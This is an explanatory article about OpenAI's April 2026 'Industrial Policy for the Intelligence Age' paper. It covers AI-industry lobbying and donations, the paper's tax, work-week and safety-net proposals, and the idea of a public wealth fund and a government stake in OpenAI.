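# OpenAI's April 2026 industrial policy paper and the AI industry's influence campaigns

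## The April 2026 paper and the report that linked it to lobbying

*Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* is a 13-page policy paper published on 6 April 2026 by OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. It contains 20 ideas for adapting the economy and public institutions to advanced AI. Industrial policy is deliberate government action to steer an economy or an industry through spending, taxes, rules or ownership. OpenAI argues that a good deal of it is needed because a transition to superintelligence is beginning. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms the most capable people at nearly all mental work. OpenAI's own definition, quoted in Cyber Daily's *OpenAI ponders the risks created by AI* (2026), is slightly stricter because it requires the AI to outperform even people who have AI to help them.

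OpenAI published the paper during a large effort by AI companies to shape the laws that will govern them. The companies publish policy papers, lobby officials, donate to election campaigns, and tell the public how AI will affect jobs. On 25 April, the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) covered OpenAI's paper and the rest of that effort in a single story.

### Authors, contents and status

The paper is the work of OpenAI's global affairs team, which deals with governments, according to Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*. OpenAI itself credits both its policy and researcher teams in its policy newsletter, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*. At an online event on the day of publication, *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026), the chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the researchers in particular for the ideas. One of them, Adrien Ecoffet, had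 never worked actively on a policy document before. Ecoffet said that during the months of drafting many colleagues had gone from writing most of their own code to having AI write it, and that they brought the resulting sense of urgency to the text.

This account comes from OpenAI's own people at a promotional event, so it is hard to judge how much the researchers changed. People who build the systems have reason to write down what they expect to happen, while a global affairs department exists to win governments over. Both motives probably shaped the paper.

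Eleven of the ideas concern the economy, including higher taxes on capital, a formal say for workers in how employers use AI, and a public wealth fund (a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or to public spending). The other nine concern safety and institutions, including audits of the most powerful models, a system for reporting accidents, and limits on governments' own use of AI. Some of the twenty ideas combine several suggestions, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI releases policy document focused on financial impacts and risks of AI* (2026) counted more than two dozen suggestions in total. OpenAI addresses some of them to lawmakers, some to employers and unions, and some to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI itself. Most of the text concerns the United States, as The Decoder's *Less work,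 equal pay* notes, though OpenAI writes that the solutions must ultimately be global.

In its announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI called the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offered them as "a starting point for discussion". Altman told Axios (2026), "Some will be good. Some will be bad." At the launch event, he said that "maybe no change at all is required". Such caution suits a subject that nobody knows much about, but it also means OpenAI could later fight an audit law without breaking a promise. The company invited comments by email and had closed the inbox by 9 June, after receiving more than 400 responses.

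### What AFP reported

Rojas (2026) argued in the AFP story *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* that AI companies are courting both the general public and officials in Europe and the United States who are weighing new rules. The firms assure the public that AI will be a force for good and "not a destroyer of jobs".

The story's first example is OpenAI's paper, and its second is the company's purchase of TBPN, a technology talk show, "to help shape the narrative". Rojas described both alongside OpenAI's recent bad publicity. The company had just halted plans for a sexually explicit chatbot after a public backlash, and it faced legal action from teenagers' families, who say that ChatGPT caused harm and even suicide.

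The main example of influence on officials is lobbying, which is paid contact with them to affect laws or decisions. When California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024, OpenAI lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, and he did (Salvaggio 2026, *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*). US federal law and the European Union's register require companies to disclose only part of their lobbying. Rojas cited campaign groups' tallies of lobbyists and budgets in Washington and Brussels, and named preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, as the industry's top legislative priority in the United States. In 2025, for example, Republicans in Congress put a moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill. The moratorium, which did not pass, would have blocked state laws including those against discrimination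 by AI systems and those protecting minors from manipulation, according to Massoglia (2025) in *Money in Politics Roundup*. By Rojas's count, preemption had failed twice in Congress by April 2026, but the effort was still active.

The story then describes Leading the Future, a campaign that spends money to support election candidates friendly to AI, and a 22-point plan for speeding up AI development in Europe, which the French company Mistral had presented in Brussels.

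Rojas quoted three people, none of them from an AI company. Alexandra Iteanu, a Paris lawyer who specialises in digital law, said that companies "are spending a fortune" to get favourable measures passed. Margarida Silva of SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that studies multinational companies, said that AI firms use methods like those of the oil and tobacco industries but have more money, and spoke of "a democratic threat". The political scientist Charles Thibout described the friendships that executives cultivate with elected officials. Rojas gave a European example, Mistral's cofounder Arthur Mensch and the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The story leaves room for doubt about whether the campaign works. Iteanu said that "lawmakers are not fooled", and Rojas added that polls regularly show Americans are highly sceptical of AI's benefits, despite all the spending in the United States.

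Rojas connects the paper to lobbying mostly by discussing them side by side, and gives no evidence that OpenAI wrote the paper to help a particular bill. AFP left out a firmer link through Chris Lehane, who heads the department that produced the paper and, by Goldman's account, is also a force behind Leading the Future.

The main actors are these:

- OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and is now a for-profit company with ChatGPT as its best-known product.
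- Sam Altman, its cofounder and chief executive, presented the paper to the press.
- Greg Brockman, also a cofounder, is OpenAI's president and a leading donor to Leading the Future.
- Chris Lehane runs OpenAI's global affairs team.
- Anthropic, a rival that makes the Claude models, has built its public message around AI safety and tighter regulation.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is among the largest spenders on lobbying and has pledged tens of millions of dollars to political groups of its own.
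- Mistral, a French start-up, presses its case in Brussels.

### A poor fit on jobs

AFP's line about jobs does not describe the paper very well, because OpenAI is not trying to persuade people that their jobs are safe. It lists "jobs and entire industries being disrupted" first among the risks, in a passage reprinted by Cyber Daily. It suggests taxing automated labour, partly because AI could shrink the payroll revenue that pays for Social Security, and it wants unemployment support to rise automatically once AI displaces enough workers. Altman warned Axios of widespread job loss. At the launch event, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, called workers' fear of replacement an "elephant in the room".

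OpenAI had sounded closer to AFP's description in its October 2025 workforce paper. There, OpenAI (2025) stressed that jobs need judgment and relationships that current models do not replicate, and that "new kinds of work and jobs" had followed past automation. The April paper keeps some of that reassurance. It uses "disruption", a milder word than "destruction", and OpenAI writes that it strongly believes the benefits of AI "will far outweigh its challenges".

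So Rojas chose an awkward example for a claim that may well hold for the industry in general. The paper may still be an influence exercise, since warnings can persuade people just as reassurances can. Mike Allen and Jim VandeHei, who interviewed Altman for Axios, thought OpenAI was trying to become the company that had warned people and offered solutions, a position Anthropic had held first.

### Are Altman and Brockman among Trump's biggest donors?

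Rojas also wrote that President Donald Trump, "a fierce opponent of AI regulation", counts Altman and Brockman among his biggest donors. Campaign finance records support this for Brockman but not for Altman.

Altman gave $1 million of his own money to the committee that organised Trump's 2025 inauguration, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO, Perplexity Give $1 Million to Trump’s Inaugural Fund* (2024). The Trump Vance Inaugural Committee's *Report of Donations Accepted* (2025) dates the gift to 13 December 2024 and puts total donations at $246.8 million, which makes Altman's share about 0.4 percent. Other donors gave the same sum, including Adobe, Altria, Amazon and the casino billionaire Miriam Adelson. The gift was still Altman's largest direct political contribution, as Massoglia points out, and he had earlier given mainly to liberal and progressive candidates.

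Larger sums went to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. MAGA Inc. spent $1.7 million supporting Matt Van Epps, a Republican who won a special election for a House seat in Tennessee. By February 2026 it had raised $305 million since the 2024 election, according to the Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026). Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million of that, about 8 percent. Each gave $12.5 million on the same day in September 2025, The Independent reported. Greg Brockman's largest previous federal contribution was $2,700, to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*.

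The table compares the two men's donations with those of other large donors. It includes one gift made after the Brennan Center's analysis, by the Wisconsin businesswoman Diane Hendricks, which The Badger Project reported in *Hendricks gave $25M to MAGA Inc., her largest recorded political donation ever* (2026).

| Donor | Amount | Recipient | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foris Dax, parent of Crypto.com | $30 million | MAGA Inc. | Brennan Center |
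| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | MAGA Inc. | Brennan Center |
| Energy Transfer and its chief executive, Kelcy Warren | $25 million | MAGA Inc. | Brennan Center |
| Diane Hendricks | $25 million | MAGA Inc. | The Badger Project |
| Jeffrey Yass, investor | $16 million | MAGA Inc. | Brennan Center |
| Tools for Humanity, a company Altman cofounded | $5 million | MAGA Inc. | Massoglia |
| Sam Altman | $1 million | Inaugural committee | Trump Vance Inaugural Committee |

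Brockman's half of the gift he made with his wife is smaller than Yass's gift but still one of the largest from any individual. Even if Altman is credited with the $5 million from Tools for Humanity, his total is $6 million, less than a quarter of what the Brockmans gave.

Altman is the paper's public face, but Brockman is the OpenAI executive who is a major Trump donor. He is helping to finance a president hostile to AI regulation while the company publishes ideas for audits and incident reporting. The Brockmans are giving their own money, not OpenAI's. When NOTUS asked about the donations, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to a post in which Brockman argued that the United States must work closely with builders and researchers so that AI develops responsibly and the country stays competitive.

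### Support or appearance

Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank who used to lead AI policy at a United Nations office, told Goldman that the paper deserves to be taken seriously "as an agenda-setting exercise". Agenda-setting is influence over which problems and remedies people discuss. For example, if legislators spend a year debating how to share the gains from superintelligence, they will spend less of that year debating whether companies should build it at all, even if OpenAI never asks anyone for a vote.

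Velasco worried that OpenAI would end up operating "under constraints it has largely helped define". Taken far enough, that is regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. For example, a safety agency might adopt as its standard the tests that the leading companies already pass. Patheos' *OpenAI's Proposed "Industrial Policy"* reproduces a passage in which OpenAI itself writes that cooperation between government and private institutions should "stave off regulatory capture".

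OpenAI gave up nothing by publishing the paper, so the paper is weak evidence of what the company intends. Stronger evidence would be a costly signal, an act that shows intent because an insincere company would not make the same sacrifice. OpenAI would send one if it backed a bill that forced audits on its own models and spent money and political favours to get it passed. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made a similar suggestion when the paper appeared, saying that the industry could use its political funding and lobbying skill to advance the agenda OpenAI had described. Leicht, whom Goldman quotes, was not optimistic, and thought the paper could be read as cover for "regulatory nihilism".

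OpenAI backed the paper's ideas with research grants of up to $100,000 and credits for using its models. These are small sums for what Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* calls an $852 billion company. Searchlight, a think tank, still found much to like in the paper and urged lawmakers to hold OpenAI to the values in it. Their ability to do so depends on whether the paper shows what OpenAI will support once a bill would bind it or mainly how the company wants to be seen, which can't be determined from the text alone.

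## What the paper proposes on work, taxes and the safety net

For most of its eleven economic ideas, OpenAI says what should change but not by how much. For example, it lists four kinds of tax that could rise but suggests no rates. The table covers all of the ideas except the public wealth fund. Most of it comes from OpenAI's one-line descriptions and The Decoder's longer summary. "Probably" marks a guess about who would pay where OpenAI doesn't say.

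| Idea | Who would act | Who would pay | What would set it off | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker voice | Employers and workers | Probably employers | An employer's plan to use AI | Whether workers could refuse a system |
| AI-first entrepreneurs | Governments, lenders, worker organisations | Probably taxpayers and lenders | A worker's wish to start a business | Size and source of the grants |
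| Right to AI | Governments and AI companies | Probably both | Nothing specific | Which models, and how much use |
| Tax base | Congress | Investors and profitable companies | Nothing specific | Rates, dates and definitions |
| Efficiency dividends | Employers and unions | Employers, with some public incentives | Lower costs from AI, or a successful pilot | Size of the incentives |
| Adaptive safety nets | Congress and benefit agencies | Probably taxpayers | Measures of disruption that cross a threshold | The measures, thresholds and funding |
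| Portable benefits | Probably Congress, employers and insurers | No clear payer | Nothing specific | Who contributes when a worker has no employer |
| Care work | Governments | Probably taxpayers | Job losses from AI | Pay, and the size of a "family benefit" |
| Grid expansion | Federal government and energy companies | Investors and taxpayers | Nothing; OpenAI wants it now | Size of the subsidies |
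| Scientific discovery | Universities, colleges and hospitals | No clear payer | Nothing specific | The budget |

### Taxing capital as wages shrink

The tax proposal rests on how the United States funds its pensions. Employers and workers pay payroll tax on wages, not profits. If AI lets companies produce the same goods with fewer workers, wages fall, profits rise, and payroll tax brings in less even while the economy grows. Pensioners still expect the same benefits, so the government has to find the money elsewhere or cut what it pays. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* points out that an ageing population already strains the system in the same way, because there are fewer contributors for each beneficiary.

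Suppose a company pays an unmarried worker $100,000 a year and then replaces that worker with AI that costs almost nothing. Under 2026 rates, the employer and the worker each owe 6.2 percent of the salary for Social Security and 1.45 percent for Medicare, the health programme for older people. The company saves the salary and its own share of payroll tax, so its profit rises by $107,650, on which it owes 21 percent in federal corporate tax.

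| Federal tax | Money goes to salary | Money goes to profit |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security | $12,400 | $0 |
| Medicare | $2,900 | $0 |
| Worker's income tax, with the standard deduction | about $13,200 | $0 |
| Corporate income tax | $0 | about $22,600 |
| **Total while the company keeps the profit** | **about $28,500** | **about $22,600** |
| Extra tax if it pays the rest to top-rate shareholders | none | about $20,200 |

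Social Security and Medicare lose $15,300 whether the company keeps the money or pays it out, unless the worker finds another job. The government as a whole collects less while the company keeps the money, and considerably more once rich shareholders receive it as dividends. In practice, much of the money is never taxed at that top rate, because pension funds own many shares and other investors can put off tax on their gains for decades by not selling.

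OpenAI blurs this distinction. In a sentence quoted in InvestmentNews' *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets*, it names Social Security, Medicaid (health cover for people on low incomes), SNAP (food aid) and housing assistance as the programmes at risk. Only Social Security relies mainly on payroll tax, which also funds the hospital part of Medicare. The other three draw on general revenue, and the states pay part of Medicaid. OpenAI also mentions labour income in the sentence, so it could argue that income tax on wages, which feeds general revenue, would shrink too. But corporate tax also feeds general revenue, and it would grow.

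The paper suggests higher taxes on corporate profits and capital gains, but these go into general revenue, so raising them would not by itself help Social Security. Congress would also have to transfer the money to the program, as it did in 2011 and 2012 to replace the revenue lost when it cut workers' payroll tax.

A separate economic argument for taxing capital more doesn't depend on forecasts about superintelligence. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that US taxes took more than a quarter of labour income but only about 5 percent of the return on software and equipment. This gap can make it profitable to replace a worker with a machine that is no better at the job.

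Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*, quotes OpenAI's four tax options: "higher taxes on capital gains at the top", taxes on corporate income, "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns" and "taxes related to automated labor". Congress could adopt either of the first two by changing a rate. The other two need definitions that nobody has agreed on. A tax on layoffs would reach a law firm that buys an AI system and dismisses ten paralegals, but it would miss a new firm that automates just as much work and never hires paralegals. A developer that spends more than it earns could also stay outside a tax on "sustained" returns for years.

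According to CFO Dive, OpenAI would pair the higher taxes with "wage-linked incentives", modelled on research tax credits, for firms that keep and retrain staff. Such credits give back some of the new revenue, and part of the money goes to firms that would have kept their workers anyway.

Altman has defended the general direction of the proposals. According to Angelo, Altman told Axios that a senior Republican feared capital would have far too much leverage over labour. Fortune (2026) reported that Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor, also argues for moving tax off labour and expects that AI could automate 80 percent of current jobs by 2030. A critic replies in *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* that the company only says what policymakers "could" do and never what OpenAI itself would pay.

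OpenAI has so far responded by paying for research. In August it gave one of 14 grants to the Tax Foundation, a think tank, to assess ways of taxing an AI economy, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The foundation will judge each option partly on neutrality, the principle that a tax shouldn't favour one activity over another. That criterion counts against a special tax on AI returns.

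### A four-day week at full pay

OpenAI proposes "efficiency dividends", in which employers would share their savings from AI with staff through better pensions, health cover, child care or time off. Employers would fund these benefits, though the state might offer them incentives to take part. The most specific version is trials of a 32-hour week "with no loss in pay", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*. Employers would have to keep output and service constant during the trial, and those that succeeded could then make the shorter week permanent or let staff bank the hours as leave.

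A worker who earns $1,000 for 40 hours costs $25 an hour. At 32 hours for the same pay, the cost is $31.25 an hour, or 25 percent more. Output per hour must therefore rise by 25 percent for the employer to get the same work for the same money, before counting the price of the AI.

That is harder than it sounds, because AI doesn't speed up every part of a job equally. If it helps with only half of a 40-hour week, workers have to do those 20 hours of work in 12, or about two-thirds faster, to save the eight hours that a four-day week requires. OpenAI has cited an experiment with 6,000 office workers in which generative AI cut time spent on email by roughly three hours a week but did not significantly cut time in meetings. The experiment tested assistants, though, and newer agents that carry out whole tasks may save more.

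Trials of a shorter week have gone well, but the evidence is limited. In Britain in 2022, 61 organisations with about 2,900 workers tried a shorter week at full pay for six months. Of these, 56 continued it after the trial, and revenue held roughly steady among those that reported it. But average hours fell only from 38 to 34, so output per hour had to rise by about 12 percent to keep production level, less than half the increase needed to go from 40 hours to 32. The employers had also volunteered, and there was no comparison group. A later study of 141 organisations in six countries did include some companies that kept their old hours. It found less burnout and more job satisfaction among workers whose hours fell, but the workers rated themselves and the researchers did not measure output directly.

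These trials show that some employers can shorten the week without AI. They are weaker evidence that AI would lead most employers to do so. An employer that only breaks even at 32 hours has passed the entire productivity gain to its staff, and most employers would rather keep some of it. OpenAI proposes incentives to persuade them but does not specify how large the incentives should be.

OpenAI asks employers and unions to experiment with a shorter workweek, but earlier proposals went further. The United Auto Workers demanded a 32-hour week in their 2023 strike, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in 2024 that would have phased in overtime pay after 32 hours, making a 40-hour week more expensive for employers.

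Quartz described OpenAI's aim as shorter hours rather than higher output. Five months later, OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* (2026), a paper for ministers of the G20 group of large economies, said that gains "may show up as more output rather than fewer hours worked". This forecast doesn't change OpenAI's position, but it suggests that shorter weeks won't arrive without pressure. OpenAI could also try a shorter week with its own staff. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, a critique, says that the OpenAI employees its author knows seem to work weekends.

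### Benefits that rise automatically

OpenAI first wants existing safety-net programmes to work quickly and at scale. It then proposes a temporary package of cash, training vouchers, more flexible unemployment benefits and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who take a worse-paid job. The package would start when measures of disruption passed a set level and end when conditions stabilised. Help would arrive faster because Congress would not have to pass a law in the middle of a crisis.

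The United States already has such a trigger for unemployment benefits. Since 1970 the federal Extended Benefits programme has offered up to 13 more weeks of payments to people who use up their regular benefits in a state with high unemployment, and the state and federal governments normally split the cost. The standard trigger has two parts:

- Over 13 weeks, the number of people drawing regular benefits averages at least 5 percent of the workers whom unemployment insurance covers.
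- That rate is at least 20 percent higher than the average for the same period in the previous two years.

In a state with 5 million covered workers, 60,000 of them on benefits, the rate is 1.2 percent. If AI put another 100,000 people on benefits at once, the rate would nearly triple to 3.2 percent, which is still too low to start the programme. States may add a second trigger based on total unemployment, but that starts at 6.5 percent, so a jump from 4 to 6 percent would not activate it either.

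Slow job losses cause further problems. People who exhaust their regular benefits drop out of the first measure even if they never find work. If unemployment stays high for more than two years, it is no longer 20 percent above its recent level, so the extra payments stop. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress had to let states compare unemployment with a third earlier year for this reason. OpenAI's plan could repeat the mistake, since unemployment can stabilise at 10 percent. A trigger based on a fixed unemployment rate, or on the share of adults in work, would be better for lasting job losses because it would not switch off just because bad conditions had persisted.

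OpenAI hasn't chosen a measure. Another of its August grants went to a commission run by two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute. The commission will link signs of disruption to suitable responses. The projects report in 2027.

Economists and think tanks have mostly argued about who should qualify. Searchlight Institute welcomed the plan but objected to OpenAI's talk of help for "industry-specific displacement", which it compared with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a now-defunct federal programme for workers who could show that they had lost their jobs because of foreign trade. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* makes the objection more bluntly: "We don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders." The objection is persuasive because when a company cuts staff after buying AI, losing a client and missing a sales target, no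 caseworker can say which of the three led to a particular person's layoff.

General unemployment insurance also has gaps. Workers must be looking for work and have earned enough over a long enough period, generally 12 months, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. A graduate whose first job disappears before it starts therefore gets nothing, even if the trigger works well. Many workers who qualify never claim benefits.

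In *Resilient by Design*, the economist Ioana Marinescu (2025) writes that research generally finds generous benefits discourage people from looking for work only to a limited extent. She adds that this concern matters less if jobs become scarce for the long term. She recommends different support for short and long disruptions. While jobs still exist, the aim is to replace lost income and help people move to new sectors.

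Wage insurance fits that first case, and the evidence for it is encouraging but mixed. Trade Adjustment Assistance paid workers aged 50 and over half the gap between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people just above and below the age limit. Those eligible went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the programme appeared to pay for itself. A randomised Canadian trial of a similar supplement in the 1990s found only small effects on employment. Neither study covered a labour market in which AI was removing many kinds of job at once, and workers who quickly took a worse job might lose that one too. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Litan does some of the design work that OpenAI left undone, costing a plan for workers whom AI displaces.

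### Worker voice, portable benefits and care jobs

OpenAI wants workers to have a formal way to influence how their employers use AI. It argues that workers know how their jobs are done, so they can direct AI towards dangerous or exhausting tasks first and object when it erodes their autonomy or pay. The company doesn't say what happens when managers disagree with them.

Unions are the usual answer to that question in the United States. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* objects that the paper never mentions collective bargaining, and that it describes what organised labour achieves but not the power needed to achieve it. The AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, made bargaining rights a central demand of its own AI agenda in 2025. Through bargaining and a strike of nearly five months in 2023, Hollywood writers won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI.

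Only about one in ten US workers belongs to a union, and the law makes it difficult to create alternatives to unions. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 forbids employers from setting up or dominating labour organisations, and regulators have applied that ban to some committees in which managers and selected staff discuss working conditions. The formal channel OpenAI proposes would therefore need a union, a design that avoids the ban or a change in the law.

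Portable benefits would follow people from job to job instead of ending when they leave an employer. This would help anyone whom AI pushes into freelance work or a new business. But family health cover through a US employer cost about $27,000 on average in 2025, of which employers paid roughly $20,000, and making benefits portable does not settle who would pay that share for people without an employer. The idea dates back to at least 2019, when Senator Mark Warner proposed legislation on it, and Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, told Goldman that most of the paper was not new. With an OpenAI grant, the Progressive Policy Institute is now designing such a system, including "livelihood insurance" that would pay out when a whole occupation changes.

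For people whose occupations disappear, OpenAI suggests work in child care, elder care, education, health and community services, where it expects human contact to stay central. It also proposes a "family benefit" for people who look after relatives, which they could combine with part-time work or study. The care package from PERI, a research institute at the University of Massachusetts, is more specific. It consists of universal child care, paid family and medical leave with support for long-term care, and a monthly child allowance.

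Pay is the main obstacle to moving into care work. The median US paralegal earned about $61,000 in 2024 and the median home health or personal care aide about $35,000. A paralegal who became an aide would lose over 40 percent of their income, and the old wage insurance scheme would have covered at most $10,000 of the $52,000 lost over two years. OpenAI calls for investment in wages, but public programmes pay for much of this care, so higher wages would mean higher public spending.

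The plan's care jobs depend on tax revenue from the companies that gain from AI, so they are only as secure as the tax proposal. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* goes further, describing the plan as a "closed loop" in which the government pays displaced workers to do government-funded jobs, with "no real economy" behind it. That overstates the problem, because looking after a child or a frail parent is useful work whoever pays for it.

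### Which ideas would cost OpenAI money?

The new taxes would cost OpenAI the most, if it makes the kind of profits they cover. OpenAI would pay some efficiency dividends as an employer, but its customers would pay most of them. Giving workers more say could slow sales if staff rejected a system. Benefits for displaced workers would cost OpenAI little unless Congress funded them with a tax on AI companies.

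Several other ideas would increase demand for OpenAI's products. Under the "Right to AI", governments would treat AI access like literacy or electricity and make basic access free or cheap. In its September paper, OpenAI asked G20 ministers to offer entrepreneurs "compute credits", which pay for the use of AI systems. Public money spent this way could easily go to OpenAI. The critique *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* notes that when private companies neglected rural America in the 1930s, the government got power lines built rather than handing out electricity coupons. A public AI service, or subsidies that people could spend with any provider, would be closer to that precedent. The September paper does recommend letting people move their data between providers, which would make it easier to leave ChatGPT.

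The proposal for AI-first entrepreneurs has the same commercial appeal. Workers would get small grants, model contracts and shared office services, and AI would do much of the administration. Salvaggio called it a product pitch. OpenAI estimates that at least 4 million Americans already use ChatGPT to help run, start or plan businesses, but planning a business is much easier than making a living from one. A laid-off customer service agent who started a business would also compete with everyone else who had the same grant and software. The smaller proposal on scientific discovery, for AI-enabled laboratories across universities, community colleges and hospitals, would create customers too.

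Grid expansion would ease a power shortage that limits OpenAI's own growth. The company proposes tax credits, subsidies or public equity stakes for new energy infrastructure, and a narrow federal power to speed up transmission lines between regions. OpenAI (2025) had already argued for more energy capacity to the White House the previous October, noting that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51. Households could also benefit, and Searchlight supports using the data centre boom to modernise the grid. OpenAI says data centres should pay their own way so that households don't subsidise them. But a data centre that pays its full electricity bill can still gain from a public subsidy that made the power line cheaper to build.

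OpenAI's June policy agenda gives some idea of its priorities. OpenAI (2026) says it supports policies that expand affordable access to AI, train workers and help small businesses adopt it. On tax reform, portable benefits and adaptive safety nets, it promises only to work with policymakers on an agenda that "contemplates" them. In a passage about data centres, it also asks for "industry-neutral" tax treatment, which would be hard to reconcile with a special tax on AI returns. One clear exception to this pattern is that OpenAI backs requirements for state regulators to charge data centres for the extra costs they impose on the grid, even though those charges would fall on OpenAI itself.

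## The public wealth fund and the talks over a government stake in OpenAI

Only one of the eleven economic ideas in OpenAI's paper concerns who owns the companies that gain from AI. That idea is a proposed Public Wealth Fund, which would give "every citizen—including those not invested in financial markets" a stake in AI-driven growth, as quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The fund could hold a diversified set of long-term assets, including shares in AI companies and in ordinary firms that adopt AI, and pay its returns directly to citizens.

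Noema supports broader ownership as a remedy for the shift of income from wages to profits. The richest tenth of US households now hold close to 90 percent of household-owned shares.

OpenAI leaves governments and AI companies to decide how the fund would get its first assets. If the government bought shares with taxes or borrowed money, taxpayers would bear the cost and the risk, whereas existing shareholders would bear the cost if companies donated shares. Congress could also require companies to hand over shares, as Altman wanted in 2021.

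### Alaska, Norway and Altman's earlier plan

Alaska has had a fund like this since 1976, when voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals into a permanent fund. Since 1982 the state has paid a yearly dividend to nearly every resident. The fund holds more than $80 billion for about 740,000 people, or over $100,000 each, yet the 2025 dividend was only $1,000. The governor cut the dividend roughly in half in 2016 to help close a budget gap, and politicians have since spent most of the fund's yearly payout on public services. OpenAI's paper only suggests direct payments, so Congress would face the same temptation to spend the money on public services instead.

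Norway saves its oil and gas revenue in a fund that held about $2 trillion in 2025, or more than $350,000 per inhabitant. The fund pays nothing to individuals, but the government spends around 3 percent of it a year through the ordinary budget. The fund may not hold more than 10 percent of the votes in any company, and it may invest only outside Norway, so it doesn't own the Norwegian companies that the government regulates.

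Both funds started with oil that the public already owned, and both received new money every year for decades. An AI fund would have no such income unless a law provided it.

Altman proposed such a law in a 2021 essay, summarised in Scrapbox's *Moore's Law for Everything*. Companies above a certain size would pay 2.5 percent of their market value each year, in shares, into an American Equity Fund. Landowners would pay 2.5 percent of their land's value, in dollars. Altman put the value of US companies at about $50 trillion, so the tax on them could have raised up to $1.25 trillion in its first year.

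This tax would apply even to a developer that makes a loss, unlike the taxes on profits in the April paper. At its latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI would owe about $31 billion in shares every year. It would have handed over about 5 percent of the company after two years and more than 20 percent after ten.

| Fund | Where the money comes from | Is paying in compulsory? | What the fund owns | Who gets the returns |
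|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska Permanent Fund | Oil and mineral income | Yes, under the state constitution | A diversified portfolio | Residents and the state budget |
| Norway's oil fund | State oil and gas revenue | Yes, by law | Foreign shares, bonds and property | The national budget |
| American Equity Fund (Altman, 2021) | Taxes on large companies and land | Yes | Shares in large US companies | Adult citizens |
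| Public Wealth Fund (OpenAI, 2026) | Undecided | Undecided | AI companies and firms that use AI | Citizens, possibly as cash |

### Who proposed a government stake, and when

OpenAI's April 2026 paper left open how to seed the fund, but Altman had already suggested an answer to the government. According to Tom's Hardware, which cites CNBC, he first pitched a government stake in OpenAI to the Trump administration in early 2025. The administration had reason to listen, because Trump had ordered the Treasury and Commerce departments that February to plan a national wealth fund. It is unclear whether Altman's first pitch included a percentage or payments to citizens. Still, the talks began about a year before the paper, so the fund was more than a topic for discussion when the paper came out.

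The idea became a public issue on 5 June, when Trump said that the federal government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that he planned to meet the companies about it, although no legal mechanism for such a scheme existed. Later that month Trump said of the public, "It would make 'em rich", a remark quoted in the headline of Hale (2026). Vice President JD Vance said that the president preferred equity to cash payouts.

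Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders agreed that the public should own part of the AI companies, but Sanders wanted a far larger stake. According to Stan, he called for 50 percent. If those shares carried half the votes, the government could block any decision that needs a shareholder majority.

The 5 percent figure comes from a *Financial Times* report of early July. Two people familiar with the talks told the newspaper that Altman saw a public financial interest in OpenAI as the best way to share the gains from AI. The government would pay no cash and would hold its shares through a new public wealth vehicle, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). ICT Business' *OpenAI Discusses Possible US Government Stake* reports that other leading American developers would each give 5 percent too, although it was unclear whether they would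 agree. Altman had raised the plan with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sanders. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1 to 5 percent, so 5 percent may have been the most OpenAI was considering.

Accounts differ on how far the talks had come. The Next Web wrote that the two sides were edging closer to a deal. But Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) cited a person familiar with the proposal who called the conversations very preliminary, and the *Financial Times* said they were at a conceptual stage. The more cautious description is more plausible, because the plan lacked both a legal basis and the other companies' consent. Anthropic had backed capital accounts for all Americans in its own paper, but Tech Times described it as "sitting it out".

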